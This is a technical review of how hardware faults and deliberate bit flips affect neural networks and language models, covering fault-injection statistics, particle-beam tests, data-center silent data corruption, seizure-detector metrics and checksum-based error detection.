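W_k is the share of numbers that belong to the group, and r_k is the group's predicted failure rate. Suppose 90% of the numbers are in a group where 1% of flips change the answer, and 10% are in a group where 50% do. The smaller group then gets about 36% of the injections, because its results are harder to predict. To avoid overcounting that group, the program weights each group's result by W_k, which gives an overall failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

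On ResNet8, a network small enough to test every fault, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes on an Nvidia H100 GPU. An established sampling method needed 740,354 injections and more than 7 hours. Both methods kept their average error within the 1-point target. But TreeFI's savings depend on its settings. Of the 88 combinations Bires and colleagues tried, 28 missed the target for at least one layer and bit position. On a larger network, where nobody can test every fault, a tester might not notice a bad setting.

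### Why random tests don't bound an attacker

A test may also produce no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this in n injections is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 9,604 injections without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.031% of the possible faults cause one. This bound is useful for cosmic rays, which hit bits at random. But an attacker may need only one bit whose fault causes a failure, and in a model with 8 billion bits, the bound allows for up to about 2.5 million of them.

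Now suppose that exactly 100 of the 8 billion bits are critical. Each random injection hits one of them with a probability of 100 in 8 billion, so the chance that 9,604 injections hit at least one is

9,604 × 100 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.012%

In more than 99.98% of such tests, the tester would find no critical bit and might conclude that the model is robust. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the tester would need about 240 million injections, which would take more than seven years at one injection per second.

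An attacker who knows the weights chooses bits deliberately, so security testers search for the most damaging faults. A successful search proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often natural faults would cause the same damage. Bires and colleagues distinguish such searches from their own method for this reason.

A search that finds no damaging flips is weak evidence that a model is safe from them. Only one of the five search methods for language models described earlier found single flips that halved Gemma-2's accuracy, so a tester who had used only the other four would have thought the model safe from such flips.

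To rule out a critical fault, a tester has to try every fault in the fault model or prove mathematically that none can do serious damage. Trying every fault is possible for single faults in small networks, as in the 37-day test of ResNet-20. But an attacker may be able to cause several faults at once. ResNet-20 has about 150 trillion possible pairs of stuck bits, and testing them all at the same speed would take almost 900,000 years.

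### Particle-beam tests

At sea level, about 13 neutrons from cosmic rays pass through each square centimetre of a chip every hour. Very few of them disturb a circuit, so observing enough errors under normal conditions would take too long. Laboratories such as ChipIR in Britain and LANSCE in the United States produce beams with a similar mix of neutron energies but far more neutrons. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, almost a billion times the natural rate.

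To convert the errors in the beam into a failure rate in normal use, the tester first divides them by the fluence, the total number of neutrons per square centimetre:

σ = errors / fluence

The result, σ, is the chip's cross-section, the area a neutron would have to hit to cause an error. Multiplying it by the number of neutrons that naturally arrive per unit area per hour gives the expected errors per hour. Engineers usually state this rate in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours.

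Suppose a chip makes 100 errors in 24 hours in this beam. The fluence is 3.5 million × 86,400 seconds, or about 3 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre, so σ is 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. Multiplying σ by 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour gives 4.3 errors per billion hours, or 4.3 FIT. A single chip would make an error about once in 26,000 years, but a data center with 100,000 of them would have one roughly every three months.

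The conversion works only if errors in the beam arise in the same way as in normal use, where two neutrons almost never disturb the same computation. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs. They tested two Nvidia GPUs, the K40 and the V100, with several image recognition networks, each for at least 24 hours. To protect commercially sensitive information, they published only relative rates, so their results don't show how often these GPUs would fail in normal use.

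In every setup, crashes and hangs were more common than silent errors. In tests of plain matrix multiplication, most silent errors corrupted several numbers at once, often a whole row or block. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, and one disturbed circuit in the scheduler can affect the whole group.

The shares of different outcomes can mislead unless their rates are also given. On the K40, 8% of the silent errors in YOLOv1, an early object detector, were critical with error-correcting memory off, and 61% with it on. According to Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, error correction mainly removed errors that wouldn't have changed the result. The remaining errors often came from circuits that error correction doesn't protect.

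The researchers then tried to reproduce the beam results by injecting faults into the instructions of a newer detector, YOLOv3. They used four fault models: a single bit flip, a random value in one result, random values in a group of 32 threads, and zeros in a group of the same size. Together, they produced critical errors about as often as the beam did. Single bit flips alone produced critical errors 3.5 times less often with 16-bit numbers and 8.7 times less often with 32-bit numbers.

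The close match between the injection and beam results is less convincing because the researchers injected faults only with pictures that had already led to critical errors in the beam. The beam result is also a share of all silent errors, since nobody can count the neutrons that had no effect, while the injection result seems to be a share of all injected faults. The difference between single bit flips and the other fault models is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the beam.

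Tonetto and colleagues found that software injection overstates the danger about fivefold, while these results suggest that it can understate the danger almost ninefold. Software injection doesn't account for faults that disappear inside the circuit, which makes the network look too fragile, or for the way one fault can spread to many numbers, which makes it look too robust. The net error depends on the chip and the fault model, so testers can't correct a software result with a standard factor.

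There is less evidence for specialized AI chips. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that the V100's tensor cores, circuits built only for matrix multiplication, corrupted single numbers more often than ordinary GPU instructions did. Single wrong numbers usually do less harm. They note that earlier beam tests of a dedicated accelerator gave a similar result. But a specialized chip can also fail completely, as the accelerator that kept outputting "bird" in a proton beam did, and a software test of single wrong numbers would probably miss that kind of failure.

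### Silent data corruption in data centers

Radiation is no longer the main cause of silent errors in data centers. Meta (2025) puts bit flips from radiation and similar causes at about one fault per million devices, and silent data corruption, often caused by silicon defects, at about a thousand times that rate.

Google has published the most detailed figures. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips have a defect that the manufacturer's tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 that the industry expects. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of computer. They consider these numbers a lower bound because their own tests also miss some defects.

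The median defective AI accelerator gave about one wrong output every 45 days of checking (916,000 per billion hours), compared with one every 51 days for the median defective ordinary processor. A short test before installation can easily miss such a chip. For one type of server, a few days of testing before use found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found another 29%, an analysis of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks in users' own software found the last 10%. When Google returned defective chips, the manufacturers couldn't reproduce the fault in 36% of cases.

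Meta uses three methods to find such machines:

- Fleetscanner runs test programs while machines are out of service for maintenance, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.
- Ripple runs tests that last from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work, and covers the fleet within days.
- Hardware Sentinel runs no tests and instead looks for suspicious patterns in program errors. Meta reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%.

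Training a large AI model keeps thousands of chips busy on one computation for weeks, so even rare errors show up. Companies have published these figures:

| Training run | Chips | Silent data corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini (2023) | A large fleet of TPUs | Expected to affect training every week or two |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,000 GPUs | 6 interruptions in 54 days |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | About 0.015% of training steps |
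| Meta (2026) | About 32,000 GPUs | 37 interruptions, including other numerical errors |

The first row comes from *Gemini* (2023), the second from *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which cites Meta's report, and the last from Salpekar and colleagues. The third is calculated from two numbers in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google's system immediately repeated any training step with suspicious results and compared checksums from each chip to find the source. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed real hardware corruption.

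Google's rate for defective accelerators fits the Llama 3 figure reasonably well. If one in a thousand of the 16,000 GPUs was defective and each gave a wrong output every 45 days, they would have given about 19 in 54 days. Meta counted six interruptions, and a lower count is plausible because many wrong outputs don't stop a training run. The estimate is rough because it applies a median from Google's chips to Meta's.

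The number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many chips are defective. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, so the count depends heavily on how quickly engineers find and remove a bad machine. Each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. The team now runs the same training steps repeatedly on individual servers and compares the saved results. Because the computation is fully repeatable, any difference points to faulty hardware.

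Running tests on defective machines avoids having to guess a fault model, but researchers can study only the defects they happen to have. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained language models on real machines that corrupt data and compared the results with those from healthy machines. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, used the same approach to study how the effect depends on model size and training stability. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) instead injected faults into the training of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU, which let the researchers choose the bit, the operation and the stage of training.

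Few laboratories have access to a fleet of this size, and many of the experiments in earlier sections used a single chip. If one chip in a thousand is defective, a laboratory would have to test about 3,000 chips for a 95% chance of including at least one defective chip.

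## Measuring the damage: accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

In the earlier example of 1,000 recordings, a fault that stopped the detector from ever reporting a seizure would raise its accuracy from 94.9% to 98%, even though the detector would miss all 20 seizures.

Accuracy can rise like this because it is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common the two kinds of recording are:

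accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

Here π is the share of recordings that contain a seizure, which is 2% in the example. Losing 10 percentage points of sensitivity therefore lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, while losing 10 points of specificity lowers it by 9.8. The imbalance is usually worse in practice. According to *Hybrid Spike-Encoded Spiking Neural Networks for Real-Time EEG Seizure Detection*, seizures typically take up less than 1% of recording time, so a detector that never raised the alarm would be more than 99% accurate.

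Some researchers use the geometric mean of the two measures, √(sensitivity × specificity), which is zero whenever either of them is zero:

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 90% | 95% | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| Never raises the alarm | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Always raises the alarm | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The geometric mean exposes both stuck detectors but doesn't distinguish between them, and they have very different consequences for a patient.

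### Scores that move past a fixed threshold

Many faults shift a detector's scores without making it stick. Suppose the detector raises the alarm at scores above 50. Its scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 10. The average is 33.55 for seizure-free recordings and 62.8 for seizures, which gives the usual specificity of 95% and sensitivity of 90%. If a fault in the last converter adds the same offset to every score, the results change as follows:

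| Offset | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 61% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| −5 | 78% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| None | 90% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| +5 | 96% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| +10 | 99% | 74.1% | 74.5% |

With an offset of −10, the detector misses about 8 of the 20 seizures instead of 2, but its accuracy is the highest in the table.

Recalibration can undo this damage completely. An offset doesn't change the order of the scores, so if every score drops by 10, lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 restores both measures. If drift shrinks every score to 70% of its original value, lowering the threshold to 35 does the same.

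Random errors are harder to correct because they spread the scores out. Suppose a fault adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The total standard deviation rises from 10 to √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, which lowers sensitivity to 82% and specificity to 88%. No threshold restores both. Raising it to 56.8, for example, brings specificity back to 95% but lowers sensitivity to 66%.

A tester can find out which kind of damage has occurred by calculating the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen seizure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen seizure-free recording. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. In the example, the AUROC is 0.98 with or without an offset, but the added noise lowers it to 0.93. If sensitivity has fallen but the AUROC hasn't, a new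 threshold will probably help.

Ordinary seizure-free recordings are enough to recalibrate the threshold for a constant offset, because their average score shows how far all the scores have moved. But the corrected threshold will be wrong when the offset changes, as it would if an attacker switched a transmitter on and off. A large offset can also push many scores to the end of the converter's range, where they all become the same number and no threshold can separate them.

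### Simulated seizure predictors

Several teams have simulated seizure detectors or predictors built from memristors, the resistive memory cells of a crossbar. Lammie, Xiang and Rahimi Azghadi (2021), in *Towards Memristive Deep Learning Systems for Real-time Mobile Epileptic Seizure Prediction*, simulated a predictor, which has to distinguish recordings made before a seizure from those made between seizures. These differences are subtler than the ones a detector relies on.

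The researchers chose five patients at random from a public collection of scalp recordings of young people with epilepsy. They converted each 30-second stretch into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency was over time, and classified it with a small image-recognition network. They simulated the network on memristors with an average resistance of 100 ohms in the low state and 2,500 ohms in the high state. They varied the number of conductance levels from 2 to 10 and the standard deviation of the low resistance from 0 to 500 ohms, and set the standard deviation of the high resistance to twice that value.

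The number of levels made little difference. Sensitivity also held up well as the cells became more variable, until the standard deviation passed 300 ohms. It then fell abruptly, because the high and low resistances had begun to overlap. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If σ is the standard deviation of the low resistance, nearly all low resistances are below 100 + 3σ and nearly all high ones are above 2,500 − 6σ. The two limits meet when σ is about 267 ohms.

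Variation affected the rate of false alarms much more than it affected sensitivity. Lammie and colleagues write that both "decreased", which could mean that the network gave fewer warnings of any kind or that both results got worse. The variation at the point of collapse was extreme. A bell curve with a mean of 100 ohms and a standard deviation of 300 ohms would make 37% of the low resistances negative, which is physically impossible. The researchers don't explain how their simulation handled those values.

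The differences between patients are more informative. These are the results for the trained network, apparently without any simulated imperfections:

| Patient | Accuracy | Sensitivity | AUROC | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 79.7% | 0.97 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 94.4% | 94.3% | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 74.2% | 80.4% | 0.85 | 8.0 |
| 19 | 96.3% | 54.7% | 0.50 | 20.6 |
| 23 | 94.4% | 79.5% | 0.96 | 7.8 |

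The predictor for patient 19 had the highest accuracy but the worst AUROC, 0.50, which means its scores were no better than guesses. This patient's data included about 25 hours between seizures and only three seizures, so a network that never gave a warning would have been right about 94% of the time. The researchers couldn't clearly explain the result, but they note that other networks also had a sensitivity near 50% for patient 19, so the cause is probably in the recordings, not the hardware.

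Some of the numbers in the table don't fit together. If each 30-second stretch counts once, patient 19's 20.6 false alarms an hour correspond to a specificity of 83%. Accuracy has to lie between sensitivity and specificity, so this patient's accuracy can't have been 96.3%. Patient 5's accuracy is also inconsistent, because it is below both of the other measures. The researchers may have counted false alarms or calculated sensitivity in an unusual way. Checking the three measures against each other is a useful way to find such inconsistencies.

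In the follow-up study *Seizure Detection and Prediction by Parallel Memristive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Lammie and colleagues (2022) simulated a network with only 10,778 parameters. For detection, they used equal numbers of recordings of healthy volunteers and of seizures. For prediction, they used data from five patients in each of two other collections. In software, the network's accuracy was 99.8% for detection and at least 97.5% for prediction. They then simulated limited converter precision, errors in the stored weights, wire resistance, variation in the range of conductances, and stuck cells.

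Accuracy could fall below 50% when 1% or more of the cells were stuck. Li and colleagues report only accuracy for these tests, so it is unclear whether the network missed seizures or raised false alarms. The accuracy figures are even harder to interpret because the mix of recordings differed between patients. The results without imperfections imply that recordings made before a seizure formed about 21% of the test data for one patient and 66% for another. A fault that stopped the network from ever predicting a seizure would therefore give an accuracy of about 79% for the first patient and 34% for the second.

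The researchers could recover part of the loss without retraining. Each weight is the difference between two conductances, so if one cell is stuck, the chip can adjust the other. Suppose a weight of 10 is stored as 16 and 6 microsiemens. If the first cell sticks at 21, setting the second to 11 restores the weight. If the first sticks at 1, the lowest possible value, the closest correction is to set the second to 1 as well. The weight is then 0, instead of the −5 that would result from leaving the second cell at 6. In the best case, with 5% of the cells stuck, this raised average accuracy by 32 percentage points.

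Some patients' results barely changed under any of the imperfections, while others' got much worse, a difference that an average over patients would hide. The researchers found no clear pattern in these differences.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RRAM-Based Bio-Inspired Circuits for Mobile Epileptic Correlation Extraction and Seizure Prediction*, reported better results for a newer predictor, with a sensitivity of 91.2% and 0.11 false alarms per hour across 13 patients. They also note that the two measures trade off against each other. This system, too, exists only in simulation.

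### Measurements on real devices

*A neuromorphic physiological signal processing system based on VO2 memristor* describes a simulated network whose neurons behave like memristors that the researchers had built and measured. The test data resembled real use more closely than a balanced set does. They consisted of one hour of continuous recording from one patient, which the researchers divided into 2,878 short clips, 31 of them with seizure activity. The network's raw output caught all 31 but also raised about 498 false alarms. Averaging the output over nine clips and applying a threshold gave a very different result:

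| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 100% | 82.51% | 82.70% |
| After averaging and threshold | 90.32% | 99.89% | 99.79% |
| A detector that never raises the alarm | 0% | 100% | 98.92% |

The averaging removed all but three false alarms and made the detector miss three clips. A detector that never raised an alarm would do much better than the raw output if judged on accuracy alone.

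The sensitivity of 90.32% is weaker evidence than it looks because the 31 clips were consecutive and lasted about 39 seconds in total, so they apparently came from a single seizure. The researchers also seem to have chosen the averaging window and threshold by comparing results on the same hour of data, which tends to overstate how well a system would perform on new recordings.

Liu, Tang and colleagues tested real memristors before any of these simulations, in *Neural signal analysis with memristor arrays towards high-efficiency brain–machine interfaces* (2020). One array filtered brain recordings into four frequency bands, and another ran a small network that sorted the recordings into normal activity, activity between seizures, and seizures. Accuracy was 96.4% with both steps in software. It fell to 95.8% with the filters on memristors and to 93.5% with the network on them too, so most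 of the loss came from the network's cells. Errors on the 540 test samples rose from about 19 to about 35, but Liu and colleagues give only the overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra errors were missed seizures.

In *Seizure detection via reservoir computing in MoS2-based charge trap memory devices* (2025), Farronato, Mannocci and colleagues used transistors whose current depends on the recent history of the signal. On recordings from slices of mouse brain, the devices and a simple classifier were right 97.5% of the time. For the three types of activity in the recordings, the classifier recognized 96%, 98.2% and 100% of examples.

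They then connected the devices to living clusters of rat brain cells. The system reported a seizure when the current changes in two devices exceeded fixed thresholds of 2.3 and 1.2 nanoamps twice in a row. It caught both seizures in the recording within 0.9 seconds. This is a good demonstration, but two seizures provide very little information about sensitivity, since even a detector that finds only 22% of seizures has a 5% chance of catching both. The fixed thresholds would also make the system vulnerable to the kind of offset in the earlier example.

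Other teams are working on similar hardware. In *Event driven neural network on a mixed signal neuromorphic processor*, Bartels, Gallou and colleagues (2025) detected seizures with a chip that combines analog and digital circuits. In *Protonic nickelate device networks for spatiotemporal neuromorphic computing*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how neighbouring devices on a film influence each other and used the results to simulate a larger network for early seizure detection. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Farronato and colleagues deliberately disturbed their hardware, and the evidence on how faults affect the sensitivity and specificity of memristor seizure detectors still seems to come from simulations.

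### When a changed answer is still right

A seizure detector has only two possible answers, so any change either corrects an error or introduces one. A language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so its answer can change and still be correct. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, November 2026) measured both how often a bit flip changes an answer and how often the change makes a correct answer wrong.

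One attack flipped bits in a cached prompt. A company with a chatbot often puts the same instructions in front of every user's question. To save time, the software processes these instructions once, stores the resulting numbers in memory, and reuses them for every request. A flipped bit in the stored numbers can affect all later requests that begin with the same instructions, until the software discards those numbers. Requests with other instructions are unaffected.

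The researchers ran Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, with vLLM, a program for running language models. They chose 30 random positions in the cached numbers and flipped either the top mantissa bit or the sign bit in software. Flips in the top exponent bit usually made the answers incoherent, which would have given the fault away. The study covers 188,340 draws, each pairing one flip with one question. Without a flip, repeated runs gave identical answers, so any difference came from the flip.

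These are the results for the top mantissa bit, for questions that the model had answered correctly without a flip:

| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Harmful share of changes | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 0.023 | 0–0.062 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 64% | 3.8% | 0.060 | 0.046–0.076 |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 0.59 | 0.40–0.76 |

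Bit flips changed programs about 25 times as often as trivia answers, but made the two wrong about equally often. A changed program can still pass its tests, whereas a trivia answer is only a few words long, so a change often produces a different answer. When the sign bit was flipped, the share of changes that were harmful was almost the same for each task, at 0.019 for programming and 0.60 for trivia.

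The figure for trivia also depends on how strictly the computer marks answers. It counted "Tamar River" as wrong because the expected answer was "Tamar". When the researchers marked the answers themselves, the harmful share for the mantissa bit fell from 0.59 to 0.47.

Answers can change without any fault. A chip that processes several requests together may round its results slightly differently depending on which requests are in the group. This alone changed 11% of the programs, almost as many as a bit flip did, but made none of them wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, it made 1.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip. A test that counted only changes could count ordinary rounding as damage. The comparison is rough because there was only one such regrouping for each question, too few to calculate intervals.

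Mantissa flips caused wrong answers mainly on questions that the model sometimes got wrong without a fault. The researchers had the model answer each question 16 times without a fault, with some randomness in its choice of words, and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. Only 11% of the trivia questions were fragile, but these accounted for all 204 cases in which a mantissa flip made an answer wrong. Half of the multiple-choice questions were fragile, and these accounted for 627 of 659 cases. The researchers had predicted this pattern before running these tests, which makes the finding more convincing. A company could use the same method to estimate how vulnerable its model is without injecting any faults, as long as it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

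A fourth task tested whether the model followed an instruction not to give medical advice. Eleven of the 30 mantissa flips made it decline a request and then make a medical claim anyway, for example that a stiff neck came from the patient's pillow. These failures occurred on only two of the 100 requests. The test included only requests that the model should refuse, so it measured sensitivity but not specificity, and could not show whether a flip also made the model refuse harmless requests.

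Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to the maintainers of vLLM in April 2026 and proposed a repair. The maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments, which is a reasonable view on the present evidence. The attacker would have to share a suitable graphics card with the victim, find the cached prompt in memory and flip a suitable bit without error correction detecting it. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can place a flip in a prompt that stays in memory for a long time. The results could still be useful for estimating the effect of natural faults, since the cause of a bit flip doesn't change its effect on the answer, but they cover only one model, one set of instructions and two bit positions.

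### Reporting the results

A tester should compare each faulty run with the golden run, recording by recording. Suppose a fault makes the seizure detector miss two seizures it used to find and find the two it used to miss. Sensitivity stays at 90%, although the fault changed four answers. Similarly, the share of correct answers that became wrong in the language model study isn't the same as the loss of accuracy, because some wrong answers may have become right.

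Comparing each recording's result with and without the fault also makes small effects easier to detect. If a fault raises the number of false alarms from 49 to 59 in 980 seizure-free recordings, specificity falls by 1.0 percentage point. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about 2 points on either side, so the difference could be chance. If the paired results show that the fault added ten false alarms and removed none, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points and the interval no longer includes zero.

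A crash during a seizure also counts as a missed seizure, because the patient gets no alarm. If the detector hangs during 2 of the 20 seizures and finds 16 of the other 18, its sensitivity is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Leaving out the crashes would give 89%. The tester also has to choose the threshold on separate data before the test.

Results for each class and each patient should accompany the averages. In the 2021 study, sensitivity averaged 77.7% across the five patients, but it was 94.3% for patient 2 and 54.7% for patient 19. For a continuous recording, false alarms per hour are easier to interpret than specificity. If the detector checks 120 separate 30-second stretches an hour, a specificity of 95% means six false alarms an hour.

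The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that every trial is independent. Recordings from one patient resemble each other, and so do results that share the same flip or the same question. If each patient contributes m recordings and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n recordings contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 recordings from 10 patients and a correlation of 0.1, this is only 92, and the interval becomes about 3.3 times as wide.

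Testers can account for such groups with a cluster bootstrap. They draw whole patients at random from the study, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the result. They repeat this many times and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Yamamoto and Matsuura drew both flips and questions this way, because each flip affected many questions and each question was tested under many flips. Their interval for the share of changed trivia answers that were harmful runs from 0.40 to 0.76. Treating every changed answer as independent would have given roughly 0.54 to 0.64, which is far too narrow.

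A report should give the worst result as well as the mean, because natural faults occur at random but an attacker can choose where to cause them. In the simulated optical network described earlier, a single phase error lowered accuracy to 93.8% on average and to 2.5% in the worst case. The gap between mean and worst was much smaller in the cached-prompt study. The average mantissa flip made 3.8% of the multiple-choice answers wrong, and no flip on any task made more than 5.8% wrong. But that is the worst of 30 random positions, so a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of all positions would do more damage.

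## Detecting and correcting faults during inference

Testers in a laboratory can compare each output with a golden run, which is a run without faults. A chip in use, such as one in a seizure detector on a patient, has no such reference, so it has to detect faults from its own calculations or the state of its circuits. Error-correcting memory protects stored bits but can't detect arithmetic errors. Designers can also add checksums on multiplications, limits on activation values, repeated computation, and sensors for clock and supply-voltage disturbances.

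### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Adding up all the entries of a layer's output, y = Wx, gives

Σᵢ yᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ) xⱼ

The expression in brackets is the sum of column j of W. The dot product of these column sums with x must therefore equal the sum of the entries of Wx. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) credits Huang and Abraham with introducing this check in 1984.

Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 5), and x is (4, 6). The outputs are

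y₁ = 2 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 14 and y₂ = 3 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 42

and they add up to 56. The column sums are 5 and 6, and 5 × 4 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a flipped bit now turns 42 into 58, the outputs add up to 72, and the mismatch of 16 reveals the error.

*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) explains how a second checksum can locate the error. This checksum multiplies each row by its row number before adding. The correct value is 1 × 14 + 2 × 42 = 98, but the faulty outputs give 130, a mismatch of 32. Dividing 32 by the first checksum's mismatch of 16 gives 2, so the second output is wrong. Subtracting 16 from that output restores it to 42.

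This repair works only if a single output is wrong. In a longer list, errors of 16 in outputs 1 and 3 would cause mismatches of 32 and 64. The ratio is again 2, so the chip would change output 2, which was right. Errors of +16 and −16 cancel in the plain checksum, so it does not detect them.

A checksum adds little arithmetic. Multiplying a 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights by one input takes almost 17 million multiplications, and the check adds only 4,096 more if the chip has the column sums ready. But the chip also has to read and add up the outputs, which takes time. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) measured an overhead of about 6% to 13% for checksums in language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*.

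Designers can save time by protecting only some of the multiplications. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that checking about 31% of the multiplication work in three language models would prevent 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from random faults. The 31% is measured in operations, so the time saved may differ.

### Why the check needs a tolerance

With integers, the two sides of the check agree exactly unless there is a fault. Many faults are harmless, so recomputing after every one wastes time. *ReaLM* (2025) therefore describes a detector for language models that triggers a recovery based on the size and frequency of errors.

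With floating-point numbers, the two sides of the check can differ without any fault, because the chip adds the numbers in a different order for each side and rounds along the way. Bfloat16, for example, can represent only multiples of 0.25 between 32 and 64. If earlier rounding has left one side at 56.12 and the other at 56.13, the chip stores them as 56 and 56.25. The detector has to tolerate differences of this size, so it also misses errors of the same size caused by faults.

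The check's classical tolerance is proportional to K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative size of a rounding step. The proof behind it requires K × u to be at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, Ma and colleagues calculate that K × u is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but 32 for bfloat16, so the proof doesn't cover bfloat16, which many language models use. When they ran the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

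Khosla measured the rounding errors instead. A GPU multiplied random bfloat16 matrices 20,000 times, which gave about 80 million fault-free mismatches. Khosla fitted a curve to the largest of them and extrapolated it to the tolerance that should give one false alarm in a million multiplications. Flipping bits in the results then gave these detection rates, with 200 trials in each cell:

| Position of the flipped bits | One flip | Four flips |
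|---|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 83% | 100% |
| Lower half of the exponent | 69% | 98% |
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Upper mantissa | 5% | 12% |
| Lowest mantissa bits | 0% | 0% |

The average for single exponent flips is 76%, well below the 90% goal Khosla set before the experiment. A tolerance 15% lower would have raised the average to 80%. But the largest mismatch in 500 fault-free multiplications was equal to this lower tolerance, so false alarms might then occur about once in several hundred multiplications.

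Even the higher tolerance probably gives more false alarms than the stated one in a million. In an earlier set of 2,000 fault-free multiplications with the same settings, the largest mismatch exceeded this tolerance. At the stated rate, the chance of this would be only 0.2%.

Khosla also found that a simple comparison with the tolerance can miss exponent flips that make the mismatch infinite or undefined. An early version of the analysis used such a comparison and missed up to 14% of the flips in some tests, although these were the most obvious errors.

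Gao and colleagues calculate a separate tolerance for each row from the mean, minimum and maximum of the numbers involved. Their method gave no false alarms in 100,000 trials for each setting. In matrices of moderate size, it caught every flip in the top four exponent bits of bfloat16 numbers but at most 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit, which only double or halve a number.

Checksums detect more faults when each one covers fewer outputs. With one type of test data and sums of 4,096 products, Gao and colleagues' method caught 40% of flips in the third-lowest exponent bit when a checksum covered 256 outputs, and none when it covered 4,096. Checking the results before the chip rounds them to 16 bits improves detection even more, because the tolerance can be about 1,000 times smaller. On Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, the complete method added 12% to the running time on average.

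All these results come from artificial bit flips. Ma and colleagues instead tried checksums on 15 production machines with real defects, while training a language model with 32-bit numbers. The check raised frequent alarms on only one machine. Other errors may have been too small to exceed the tolerance or may have occurred outside the multiplications. Running the check also left the chips less busy, which may have made errors rarer.

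The result is weaker evidence against checksums than it appears, because some of the machines may have had few errors to detect. In a separate test without checksums, six of the 15 machines produced no wrong values in the forward pass, the part of training that resembles inference.

### When the stored weights are already wrong

Suppose the fault is in memory and changes the weight 5 in the example to 21 before the multiplication. The outputs are now 14 and 138, which add up to 152. If the chip calculates the column sums from the same corrupted weights, it gets 5 and 22, and 5 × 4 + 22 × 6 is also 152. The check passes because the chip multiplied the corrupted weights correctly.

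Storing the column sums before a fault occurs solves this problem. The original sums, 5 and 6, still give 56, and the mismatch with 152 exposes the fault. The chip can also add up the weights as it loads them and compare the sums with the stored ones, without waiting for an input.

An attacker who knows the method can get around a simple sum. Flipping one bit in each weight of the second column changes the 1 to 5 and the 5 to 1. The column sum is still 6, but the outputs change from 14 and 42 to 38 and 18. The reference therefore has to depend on a secret key, so that the attacker can't work out which flips cancel.

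Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, hide such a reference inside the model. Their program finds the layers where random flips do the most damage and calculates error-correcting check bits for the highest bits of those layers' weights. It then writes the check bits into the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, so the model takes up no extra memory. A secret key determines how the check bits are hidden and which weights share a group, making it hard for an attacker to aim several flips at the same group.

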